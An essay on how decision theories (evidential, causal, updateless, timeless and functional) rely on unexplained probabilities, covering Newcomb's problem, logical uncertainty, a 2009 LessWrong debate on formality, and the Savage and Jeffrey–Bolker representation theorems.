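# How decision theories justify their primitive probabilities, and how logical uncertainty affects them

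## What decision theories take as given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the best-known theories, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule takes these probabilities as given, and if they are wrong, following the rule can lead to a bad choice. This leaves open where the probabilities come from and what would justify them.

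Changing a probability can change what a decision theory recommends. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat. She gives the year a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and gives staying at home a utility of 100 either way. If she thinks the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go. At 40%, the expected utility is 92, so she should stay at home. Her utilities are the same in both cases, and the rule of maximizing expected utility gives her no way to tell which probability is right.

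Decision theorists mostly take an agent's probabilities as given. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) cites a 2020 paper in which Levinstein and Soares "take for granted" that the agent has a credence function (a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1). Sjölander objects that they never explain how this function relates to objective reality. To address this, Sjölander writes the agent's beliefs into the model as a variable, M, which can differ between agents. This makes the omission explicit but does not supply the missing explanation. Sjölander's proof that one decision theory serves a population better than another assumes that the agents' models are correct. Probabilities are primitives of every theory that maximises expected utility, in the sense that the theory uses them without defining or deriving them.

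### One formula, three readings

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared rule in a form that leaves the disputed part open. In simplified notation, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o, given a) × U(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of each outcome and Σ means that one adds up the results. The dispute is about the words "given a". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who held that rival decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and not about what is valuable. Three theories fill the open slot differently:

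- Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses P(o | a), the probability of the outcome conditional on the news that the agent performs *a*.
- Causal decision theory (CDT) uses P_a(o), the probability of the outcome on the supposition that something brings *a* about.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, uses P_Y(E), the probability that certain programs run in a certain way on the supposition that the agent's own program returns the output Y.

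The evidential reading is the easiest to define because probability theory already has conditional probabilities. P(o | a) is the probability of *o* and *a* together, divided by the probability of *a*, provided that the probability of *a* is not zero. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an evidential agent needs only correlations. It could watch similar agents face the same decision, record what they saw, did and received, and estimate the probabilities from the record. But the agent must have a prior, the credences it starts with before it has any record, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the EDT formula does not specify how to construct a consistent one. They add that this may be hard if the agent has beliefs about its own actions, because the prior must then assign probabilities to claims about what the formula itself will recommend.

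Causal decision theorists think conditional probability is the wrong tool because it depends on what we would learn from an act, so they use a causal probability that depends on what the act would do. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learned that a sensible person had picked up the $1, we would suspect a hidden reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if the same person had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would just have been poorer.

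Decision theorists disagree about how to compute P_a(o). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one answer to a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker, who suggested using the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do *a*, then *o* would happen". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a method due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which adds to the agent's credences a graph of arrows from causes to effects. One sets the act to *a*, follows the arrows from it to recalculate whatever it affects, and leaves everything else unchanged. A causal agent using this method needs both the credences and the graph. It can't calculate the causal probabilities from its credences in *a* and *o* alone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, explains that what would happen if *a* were the case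 generally depends on the laws of nature and on particular facts beyond *a* and *o*.

### Newcomb's problem

In everyday choices the evidential and causal probabilities usually agree, because an act that helps to cause an outcome is also evidence for it. The standard case in which they differ is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice. The opaque box holds the $1,000,000 if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and nothing if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

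| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that utility is proportional to money. An evidential agent treats her own choice as news about the prediction. Her credence that the million is there is 0.99 on the news that she takes one box and 0.01 on the news that she takes two:

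- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, and by a wide margin. A causal agent reasons that the predictor has already come and gone, so that nothing she does now can fill or empty the opaque box. Let *q* be her credence that the million is there. Since her act has no effect on the contents, *q* is the same in both calculations:

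- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one whatever *q* is, so the causal agent does not need to know *q*. This makes Newcomb's problem unusually easy for CDT, because in most decisions the answer would depend on such a probability.

With the sums of money in Nozick's puzzle, the evidential calculation favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) requires the predictor to be right with the same probability among people who take one box as among people who take two. Being right 99% of the time overall would not be enough. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone, it is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty. One-boxers then get nothing, and an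 evidential agent who knew this would take both boxes.

Neal also makes explicit a step that most accounts of the problem omit. The predictor's accuracy is a frequency that an outside observer could measure. The agent needs a credence of her own, and she knows a great deal that the observer does not, such as that she lives in Paris, has a headache, or feels an initial pull towards one box. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that none of this should rationally make much difference to her credence that the prediction is correct, given her choice. The 0.99 in the evidential calculation is therefore partly stipulated, and an agent outside a thought experiment would have to justify it.

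After fifty-seven years of debate, there is still no consensus on what to do in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Defenders of two-boxing ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. Neal recommends taking both boxes if the predictor could be built with present technology, but only one if the predictor is so accurate that it must simulate the agent's thoughts, because the agent might then be the simulation. The two camps accept each other's arithmetic but disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility.

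The same split appears in more realistic cases. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets the utility of smoking without cancer at 1, neither at 0, smoking with cancer at −9, and cancer without smoking at −10. If the agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not, smoking has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining has one of −2, so an evidential agent abstains. A causal agent gives cancer the same probability either way, finds smoking better by exactly 1, and smokes. Many people who find one-boxing attractive find abstaining here absurd, which is one reason the argument between the two theories has lasted so long.

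### Dai's updateless theory

Dai set out his theory in a post on the web forum LessWrong, and the setting is a computer program's. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, invites the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm and to ask what follows, as a matter of mathematics, from its returning one output instead of another. The algorithm works like this:

1. The agent is a program with source code S. It has access to S and receives an input X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string Y, and that output is its decision.
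2. S comes with a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on, whose running matters to it. They stand for the ways the universe might be, and some of them contain S as a part.
3. S also comes with a utility function, which assigns a value to each combination of execution histories E1, E2 and so on. An execution history is a full record of what a program does when it runs.
4. For each candidate output Y, a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" looks at the programs and produces P_Y, a probability distribution over the combinations of execution histories, on the supposition that S returns Y when it receives X.
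5. For each Y, S multiplies the probability of every combination by its utility and adds up the results. It returns the Y with the highest total.

The last step is the familiar formula with execution histories in place of outcomes, and all the difficulty is now in step 4. McAllister restates the theory in exact notation in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, where the mathematical intuition is a function M that takes an input, an output and a combination of histories and returns a probability. The only requirements are that M's values are non-negative and add up to 1 for each input and output. Dai does not explain where these values come from. EDT also takes its prior as given, as CDT does its causal probabilities, but Dai's version has the merit of naming the part it leaves unexplained.

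In Newcomb's problem, S's choice depends on the probabilities that the mathematical intuition supplies. The problem can be written as a program in which the predictor consults a model of S and fills the boxes accordingly, after which the program calls S to make the choice. If the mathematical intuition gives a 0.99 probability that the model's answer matches S's, whichever output S considers, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so S takes one. If it instead gave the model's answer the same probability *q* for every output, S would take both. Dai plainly intends some link between the two answers, since he counts what happens in other programs logically equivalent to S among the consequences of S's output. But the maximisation in step 5 works with either set of probabilities.

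An evidential agent who makes an observation revises her credences before choosing. UDT is called "updateless" because Dai's algorithm does not revise its probabilities on the input X. His first example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent who updates on that fact usually sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. Dai's algorithm still gives the tails branch its original weight of one half. Paying therefore costs $50 on average and gains $5,000 multiplied by however much it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. Paying is worthwhile if S's output raises that probability by more than one percentage point, and whether it does again depends on the mathematical intuition.

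Dai revised the theory in 2010 because an agent using the original version could fail to coordinate with copies of itself. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but she receives nothing if a simulation of her, shown the opposite result, would have chosen differently. The original algorithm considers one input at a time. If its intuition M assigns a high probability to the simulation taking $10, then taking $10 looks best. The revised version, UDT1.1, compares complete plans that map every input to an output, such as "take $20 whatever the coin shows". It selects the best plan and then follows it for the input it has received, so it always gets the $20. M now takes a plan as its argument instead of an input and an output, but the theory still doesn't specify how M works.

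### Uncertainty about mathematics

The mathematical intuition has to assign probabilities to what programs do, even when the agent can read every line of their code. This uncertainty differs in kind from uncertainty about the physical world. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a computer that runs a known program. If the program's output depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room has seen, no amount of thought will reveal how the coin fell, so someone has to look. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, no observation is needed, because the definition of pi fixes the answer and anyone with enough time could calculate it. For a person who has not done the calculation, a credence of about 50% in "odd" seems sensible.

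This second sort of uncertainty, about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty. Thinking can reduce it without new evidence from the world. Most practical problems involve both kinds. For example, an engineer may be unsure both what load a bridge will carry and what her equations imply about that load.

Mathematicians often face logical uncertainty, and they seem to handle it by something like weighing evidence. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof of a bound on the gaps between prime numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but they could not say how much more confident they should be. Ordinary probability theory does not help because it assumes logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical consequence of what one believes.

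Dai called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem, and described even his use of expected utility for it as a temporary placeholder. The difficulty is sharpest when the agent reasons about its own decision, because a program's decision is the same kind of fact as the digit of pi. The code S and the input X together determine the output, but the agent does not know that output while it deliberates. It must work out what would follow from each of several candidate outputs, although S will return only one of them on X and the others are mathematically impossible.

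## What it means for a decision theory to be fully formal

In August 2009, readers of LessWrong argued over whether a decision theory can leave its probabilities unexplained and still count as formal. The argument arose over timeless decision theory (TDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky's rival to Dai's theory. Yudkowsky had claimed that TDT solved Newcomb's problem but had not written it up. After repeated requests, he gave a short outline in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009). Under TDT, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, including the output of every copy and simulation of that computation. The outline had one equation, and readers had to reconstruct most of the rest from the published literature.

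One reader accused several people, including Dai, of refusing to formalise the theory. Dai replied by copying out the design of his algorithm and asking which part was insufficiently formal. He granted that his "mathematical intuition" was a black box, but called this "an unsolved problem, not refusal to formalize". He said that EDT uses a "prior" without explaining where it comes from, and that CDT also treats "causal probability" as a black box.

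The reader conceded at once that Dai's theory was formal enough and said the complaint was about Yudkowsky's. Dai answered that he had never claimed to understand Yudkowsky's theory well enough to formalise it, and the reader apologised and edited the comment. Neither asked whether the three black boxes are really alike.

### Four standards of formality

Whether they are alike depends partly on what "formal" means. There are at least four standards, and a theory can meet some of them without meeting the others:

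- Schema: once somebody supplies the inputs, the theory determines which acts are best.
- Observable inputs: the theory ties its inputs to something an outsider could in principle observe, such as the agent's preferences.
- Complete procedure: the theory leads from a description of the problem to an act, and nobody has to fill in numbers along the way.
- Justified inputs: the theory also gives a good reason for using these inputs and not others.

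Most of what decision theorists write down is a schema. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula for CDT as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where K runs over "dependency hypotheses". Each of these is a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. P(K) is her credence in the hypothesis, and u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if the hypothesis is true. In Newcomb's problem there are two: that the million is in the opaque box whatever she does, and that the box is empty whatever she does. Once she has the list of hypotheses, her credences and her utilities, the best act follows by arithmetic. But the formula includes no method for drawing up the list.

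Vanessa Kosoy, who presented her work at a 2025 conference on agent foundations, has defined several theories side by side as schemas. She begins with what the theories share: a set of possible courses of events, a set of policies (a policy is a complete plan for what to do in each situation), and a loss for each course of events, which works like a utility with the sign reversed. She then adds what each theory needs of its own:

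- Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, needs a probability distribution for every policy. The distribution represents what would happen if the agent's algorithm followed that policy.
- CDT also needs a distribution for every policy, but gives it a causal reading and adds a restriction. Any two policies must give the same probability to a course of events that is compatible with both.
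- EDT needs a single set of beliefs and a tree of decision points. At each point the agent conditions on having reached it and on the policy she is considering.

In each theory, the agent then minimises expected loss. The restriction on CDT rules out counterfactual mugging, for example. If Omega's coin lands tails, the agent never has to choose, so "tails, and Omega pays" is compatible with policies of both paying and refusing on heads. But Omega is far more likely to pay an agent whose policy is to pay on heads.

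Kosoy's definitions are exact enough for her to prove theorems about when the theories recommend the same policy. They contain no method for finding the probability distributions, which are simply given. Kosoy is open about this. She uses FDT as the "gold standard" for comparing theories, and also notes that nobody knows how to give its logical counterfactuals a strict meaning. (A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a mathematical fact were otherwise, such as the output of one's own algorithm.)

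A schema can also leave some of the probabilities it uses undefined. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent can see into the box that may hold the million, and the predictor fills it only if it expects that she would take one box on seeing it empty. If she would, the box is never empty. "She sees an empty box and takes only that box" therefore has probability zero, and the conditional probability that EDT needs is undefined.

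To turn a schema into a complete procedure, a decision theory also needs a way to translate a real problem into a formal structure. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* wrote that a theory should have one part that does this translation and another that takes the structure and returns a decision. The reader could not follow Yudkowsky's equation because the structure was unclear, and asked, for instance, why his graph of causes would never contain a loop. EDT and CDT mostly leave the translation to whoever applies them. In Newcomb's problem, a philosopher reads the story, decides that the predictor is 99% accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and enters the numbers.

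A complete procedure might still use bad probabilities, and another of Kosoy's examples shows how hard it can be to say which probabilities are good. Omega tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. She can press button C for a certain $3. Or she can press A or B, either of which pays $4 if Omega predicts that she would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. Pressing A is worth $4 times her credence that she would also have pressed A in the other case, so it beats C only if that credence is above 75%. If she spreads her credence evenly over the three buttons, A and B are each worth about $1.33, and C is the best choice under both EDT and CDT.

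Kosoy finds that the agent can get stuck with the worse action even when her beliefs about herself are accurate. An agent who is nearly certain that she presses C will press C, while one who is nearly certain that she presses A will press A and end up a dollar richer. Both beliefs are correct, so a justification for starting with one rather than the other would have to come from something other than accuracy.

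With these distinctions the three theories compare as follows, taking UDT as Dai presented it in 2009.

| | Schema | Observable inputs | Complete procedure | Justified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes, except where it conditions on an event of probability zero | Partly | No | Disputed |
| CDT | Yes, given the dependency hypotheses | Partly | No | Disputed |
| UDT | Yes, given the mathematical intuition | No | No | No |

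EDT and CDT are marked "partly" for observable inputs because of representation theorems, which are proofs that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Dai offered no comparable link between P_Y and anything an observer could check. Entries are marked "disputed" where philosophers have long argued about which priors and causal judgements are reasonable. UDT is marked "no" rather than "disputed" because Dai did not propose a justification.

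### Dai's parity argument

Dai's reply was only a few sentences long. Spelled out, it needs something like these steps:

1. EDT and CDT are formal theories.
2. Each relies on probabilities that it does not explain.
3. UDT's mathematical intuition is an unexplained source of probabilities of the same kind.
4. Theories with the same kind of gap are equally formal, if they are alike in other respects.
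5. So UDT is as formal as EDT and CDT.

EDT and CDT rely on unexplained probabilities. Whether they are formal depends on the standard. They are formal as schemas, and so is UDT, since anyone who had the mathematical intuition could compute the best output. None of the three is a complete procedure. EDT comes no closer than UDT, even though "prior" sounds like a smaller omission than "mathematical intuition". The prior would have to cover every observation the agent might make and every act she might consider, and nobody has written one down. If a theory only has to be a schema to count as formal, the argument that UDT is as formal as EDT and CDT succeeds, and it was enough to answer the charge that Dai had refused to formalise anything.

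The claim that the gaps are of the same kind is weak. In EDT, all the conditional probabilities come from one prior, so they must fit together. If an agent assigns probability 0.9 to taking one box, and the million has probability 0.99 given one box and 0.01 given two, then her overall credence in the million must be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. A credence of 0.5 would contradict her other probabilities. In UDT, each P_Y must be a probability distribution, but no rule connects the distributions for different outputs.

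There were also no agreed rules for the mathematical content. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Dai remarked that nobody knew how to assign a probability to P = NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly, or whether doing so made sense. Yudkowsky answered that people reason with logical uncertainty all the time, apparently to good effect, but agreed that he had no formal theory of it. The probability axioms at least rule out some priors for EDT, although a defender of parity could point out that they do not constrain it much, since they permit absurd priors as well as sensible ones.

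P_Y also combines two things that CDT represents separately. In Joyce's formula, P(K) represents what the agent believes about the world, and the dependency hypotheses represent what her acts could change, so a critic can accept one and reject the other. Suppose a UDT agent's mathematical intuition gives a 0.99 probability to the million on the supposition that the agent takes one box. That number might reflect a belief that most agents of this type take one box, or the view that the predictor's model would return whatever the agent returns. Only the second is a reason to take one box, and a critic cannot tell from the number alone which one it reflects.

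A prior is also a fixed set of credences, whereas the mathematical intuition is a process, and how it runs can affect how well the agent does. Dai used the prisoner's dilemma as an example. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two similar agents play in turn. If the second agent's mathematical intuition simulates the first agent completely, the second agent learns the first's move for certain. The two choices then no longer seem connected, so the second agent defects, and the first agent, foreseeing this, defects too. A less thorough mathematical intuition might have left them both better off. Dai noted that his theory does not optimise the mathematical intuition, and listed this as an unsolved problem.

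UDT leaves its decision rule unfinished as well as its inputs. The expected-utility rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is a placeholder, whereas defenders of EDT and CDT do not usually regard theirs as temporary. The parity argument therefore shows that UDT is a schema like its rivals, but UDT leaves more for later work.

### Notation and the search for flaws

Yudkowsky and Dai later disagreed about how much detail a theory needs. Yudkowsky thought he had explained TDT well enough for any philosophically competent person who had read the background books to reconstruct it. Dai said the outline had given him an intuitive understanding and some research ideas, but not enough detail to look for flaws. He proposed, as a standard for scientific publication, that readers should be able to find an idea's flaws from its description. Otherwise a reader who gets stuck while reconstructing the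 theory can't tell whether the mistake is the author's or their own, and will probably give up.

Yudkowsky replied that TDT had two main formal parts. He had written one of them as an equation, though it contained a black box that he had not finished formalising. The other was a causal graph of the kind Pearl had already described in detail, with additions for logical uncertainty that he could explain only informally. He could have attached Greek letters to his key concepts, he said, but causal decision theorists had done that and made CDT look much more formal than it was. In his view the symbols had kept them from noticing how much work remained. (He had complained elsewhere that CDT's counterfactuals fall from heaven.)

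Both of them have a point. A symbol such as P_a marks where a number goes, and readers can easily mistake this for a way of finding the number. But notation can also expose a gap. Dai wrote his algorithm as a series of steps, so a reader can see exactly which step is missing. The steps were also clear enough for Dai himself to find a fault in how the algorithm considered one input at a time.

The black box makes even that fault hard to establish. In Dai's example, two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must output A or B, and they gain 20 units of utility if their outputs differ and nothing if they match. Dai argued that the original algorithm would not reliably solve this game. McAllister then found values for the mathematical intuition M with which the original algorithm does solve it. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the LessWrong discussions, called this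 cheating. He pointed out that anyone free to choose M can make the agent pick any act, and so can "prove" that some version of the agent succeeds at any problem or that some version makes the worst possible choice.

McAllister tried to answer the objection by placing conditions on M that do not mention which act is right. M had to assign probability 1 to a single outcome for each output, the agent had to receive the utility it expected, and M had to be correct about what would have happened if someone had intervened to change one copy's output. A case-by-case check left only two possible functions. With one, the copies output A and B, and with the other, B and A, so the agent wins either way.

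Nesov objected that nothing in the game favours A and B over B and A, so a reasonable M should be uncertain between them, whereas McAllister had required certainty. He also thought M should be a general algorithm whose probabilities change as it receives more computing power, not a table filled in for one game. McAllister did not expect the conditions to work in general, but they are a useful example of what axioms for the mathematical intuition might look like, and of how far a few of them can narrow the choice in a simple case.

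This is awkward for Dai by his own standard. When an agent using UDT does badly, a defender can blame the agent's mathematical intuition rather than the theory. A defender of EDT can also blame the prior, but less freely, because the prior must obey the probability axioms and it determines the conditional probabilities.

### Whether a theory of choice needs a theory of belief

One response is that decision theory was never meant to supply probabilities. We use logic to work out what follows from our premises, and other subjects to judge whether the premises are true. In the same way, a theory of choice could specify what an agent should do given her beliefs, and we could leave the beliefs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. If she is wrong about whether her boat is seaworthy, a surveyor can correct her without changing her decision theory. Yudkowsky made a related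 point in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He argued that philosophical dilemmas supply the causal structure of reality in the story because working it out is as hard as building a general artificial intelligence.

This seems right as a defence of schemas, and it means that a theory of what makes a choice rational need not be a complete procedure. Dai's purpose was partly different, since he asked what an AI's decision algorithm should compute. A program cannot run with a component missing, so anyone building the agent needs the complete procedure, whoever supplies the missing part.

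But the division of labour works only if the missing beliefs are not the subject of the dispute. In Newcomb's problem, the dispute is about which probability should guide the choice. EDT uses the conditional probability, which the prior fixes whenever the condition has a probability above zero, so it can leave the prior to epistemology without giving up its distinctive claim. CDT gives part of an answer by requiring hypotheses about what depends on the agent's acts, but it still needs an account of what makes a hypothesis causal. UDT addresses a different dispute, about whether to update, since Dai's algorithm explicitly does not update on its input. But it relies on the mathematical intuition for what would follow from each output, and in Newcomb's problem that determines whether the agent takes one box or two.

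Gary Drescher raised this worry about TDT in 2009, suggesting that Yudkowsky's formalism might be postulating the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem instead of deriving it. When Yudkowsky supposes that the agent's computation returns a different result, he also changes the result of the predictor's simulation, and the two sides disagree about whether he may do that. Drescher thought the objection became more important when the agent and the simulation run code that is only approximately similar. If the code is identical, it is at least clear which other outputs should change along with the agent's own, but if it is merely similar, somebody has to decide how similar is enough, and neither Yudkowsky's equation nor Dai's contains a rule for that.

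## Where an evidential theory's prior comes from

An evidential agent can rely on epistemology for her prior only if epistemology supplies one. Some theorists try to derive the prior from the agent's preferences, while others look for a general rule for assigning credences before any evidence. Dai has suggested that the prior may be part of what the agent values rather than a belief.

### Preferences as the source

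Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of choice on inferences of this kind. Weisberg explains in *Varieties of Bayesianism* that the theory's states are the ways the world might be, its outcomes are the things the agent cares about, and its acts are functions that assign an outcome to each state. Savage starts with the agent's preferences among acts and derives probabilities and utilities from them.

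Savage tests whether an agent considers two events E and F equally likely by having her compare two bets. One gives her the better of two prizes if E happens and the worse if F happens, and the other swaps the prizes. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, E and F are equally probable for her. One of Savage's axioms requires her answer to be the same for every such pair of prizes. If her preferences obey this and his other axioms, exactly one probability function fits her preferences. They also determine her utility function, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

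Savage derives a unique probability function because he requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including ones that the world could never produce. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble in which tomorrow's weather is fine if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't determine the weather, so the agent has to imagine a gamble that nobody could offer her.

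Savage's states must also be independent of what the agent does. Weisberg illustrates the problem with a driver who parks in a rough neighbourhood, where a stranger offers to "protect" the car for $10. If the states are "the windshield gets smashed" and "it doesn't", keeping the $10 is better in both, so refusing has the higher expected utility on Savage's formula whatever the probabilities are. But a driver who refuses can expect a smashed windshield. Savage's remedy was to choose different states, such as "smashed only if I don't pay" and "smashed whatever I do". Weisberg objects that this requires a general theory of how to choose states. The obvious requirement is that the states be probabilistically independent of the acts, but Savage cannot express it, because acts have no probabilities in his framework. Broome classes Savage's theory as causal, which makes it an awkward source for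 an evidential agent's prior.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and his theory became the standard version of EDT. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions, each with a probability and a utility. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. Suppose an agent values a swim with friends at 10 without cramp and −30 with it, and her credence in cramp is 5% if she swims. The swim is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8. This calculation uses the credences she already has in cramp and no cramp, so nobody has to offer her an impossible gamble.

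Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. The agent must have a complete ranking of propositions that is continuous in a technical sense and meets two further conditions. One is averaging: if A is better than B and they cannot both be true, "A or B" must lie strictly between them. (This excludes propositions with probability zero, apart from the impossible one, since adding such a B to A would leave A's value unchanged. The undefined conditional probabilities that troubled EDT in Kosoy's example therefore can't arise, but only because the theorem leaves those cases out.)

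The other condition, impartiality, is about a test for equal probability. Take two equally good propositions, A and B, and a third, C, that is better or worse, no two of which can be true together. Suppose A and B are worth 0, C is worth 10, and A and C each have probability 0.1. "A or C" is then worth 5. If B also has probability 0.1, "B or C" is worth 5 too, but if B has probability 0.3, "B or C" is worth only 2.5. The agent is therefore indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" exactly when she considers A and B equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every such C. Broome admits that this explanation is unsatisfactory, because it relies on the weighted average that the theorem is supposed to establish. He finds the same fault in Savage's axiom about prizes.

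### Different priors for the same preferences

Bolker's theorem guarantees that some probability function P and some utility function V fit the agent's preferences. It does not single out one pair. If P and V fit, then so do

P'(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V'(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that V' rises whenever V rises and the ranking stays the same. Second, cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X, so that no probability turns negative. Finally, cV(X) + d must equal 1 when X is the proposition that is true in every possible world, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The new pair obeys the averaging formula because the old probabilities add up across incompatible propositions, and so do the old products of probability and utility. P' and P' × V' are combinations of those two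 quantities, so they add up as well.

For example, suppose that an agent thinks a good world and a bad world equally likely and gives them values of 1 and −1. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 produces a second description of the same agent:

| | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good world | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Bad world | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

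In the new description she is three times as confident of the good world, but the bad world is three times as far from zero. Her preferences are the same in both descriptions. The example is simplified, because the theorem needs an atomless algebra, in which one can always divide a possible proposition into smaller possible ones. If there were only two indivisible worlds, her preferences would show little more than that she ranks the good world above the bad one, and any probability between 0 and 1 would fit. The finer propositions rule out most of these alternatives, but the family given by the two formulas remains.

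The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an evidential agent has a credence of 0.5 that she will take one box, has a credence of 0.99 that the predictor is right whichever choice she makes, and cares only about money. If we measure her utility in millions of dollars above or below the $500,500 she expects overall, and set a, c and d to 1 and b to 0, her credence that she will take one box becomes about 0.745 in the new description. Her credence that the predictor is right becomes about 0.997 if she takes one box and 0.971 if she takes two, and her utility is no longer linear in money. She still prefers taking one box, and her ranking of all other propositions is also unchanged, so an observer who knew all her preferences could not work out that her credence in the predictor was 0.99.

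Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation for this looseness, which is that Savage's impossible gambles provide extra data, so a theory without them has less data to work with. The one exception is when the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit. Any value of c other than zero would then make some probability negative, so c must be zero and only one probability function fits. But Broome cannot find an intuitive description of the preferences that would give an agent such utilities. A ranking with no best and no worst proposition is not enough, and he does not think it clear what else is needed.

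A defender of Jeffrey could instead add data about the agent's comparative beliefs. If the agent in the table above can tell us whether she considers the two worlds equally likely, we can discard one of the descriptions. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes "epistemic" approaches, which measure belief through relations among beliefs, from decision-theoretic ones, which measure it through preference and choice. Konek explores several ways to explain credence through comparative beliefs such as "rain is more likely than snow", and Joyce uses such comparisons in a theorem that also covers CDT. Adding comparative beliefs is a good reply to the charge that the prior is underdetermined, but it gives up the claim that preferences are the source of the prior, since part of the prior now comes from beliefs that the agent's preferences do not reveal.

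### Whether a representation can justify a prior

Even a unique representation might not be a justification. Weisberg sets out the argument that would make it one, which has three premises. The first is that rational preferences obey the axioms. The second is that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms prefers whatever has the higher expected utility under a certain probability function. The third is that this function describes that person's actual credences. The conclusion is that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability.

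Critics have traditionally attacked the claim that rationality requires the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which it seems reasonable to violate Savage's independence axiom. Under that axiom, if two acts have the same outcome when some event fails to occur, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. Jeffrey's theory does not need the independence axiom, so Allais's choices do not threaten it in the same way. But it does need the atomless algebra, and few people have preferences about infinitely divisible propositions. Joyce replies that a rational agent's preferences need only be extendable to a ranking of the propositions in that algebra.

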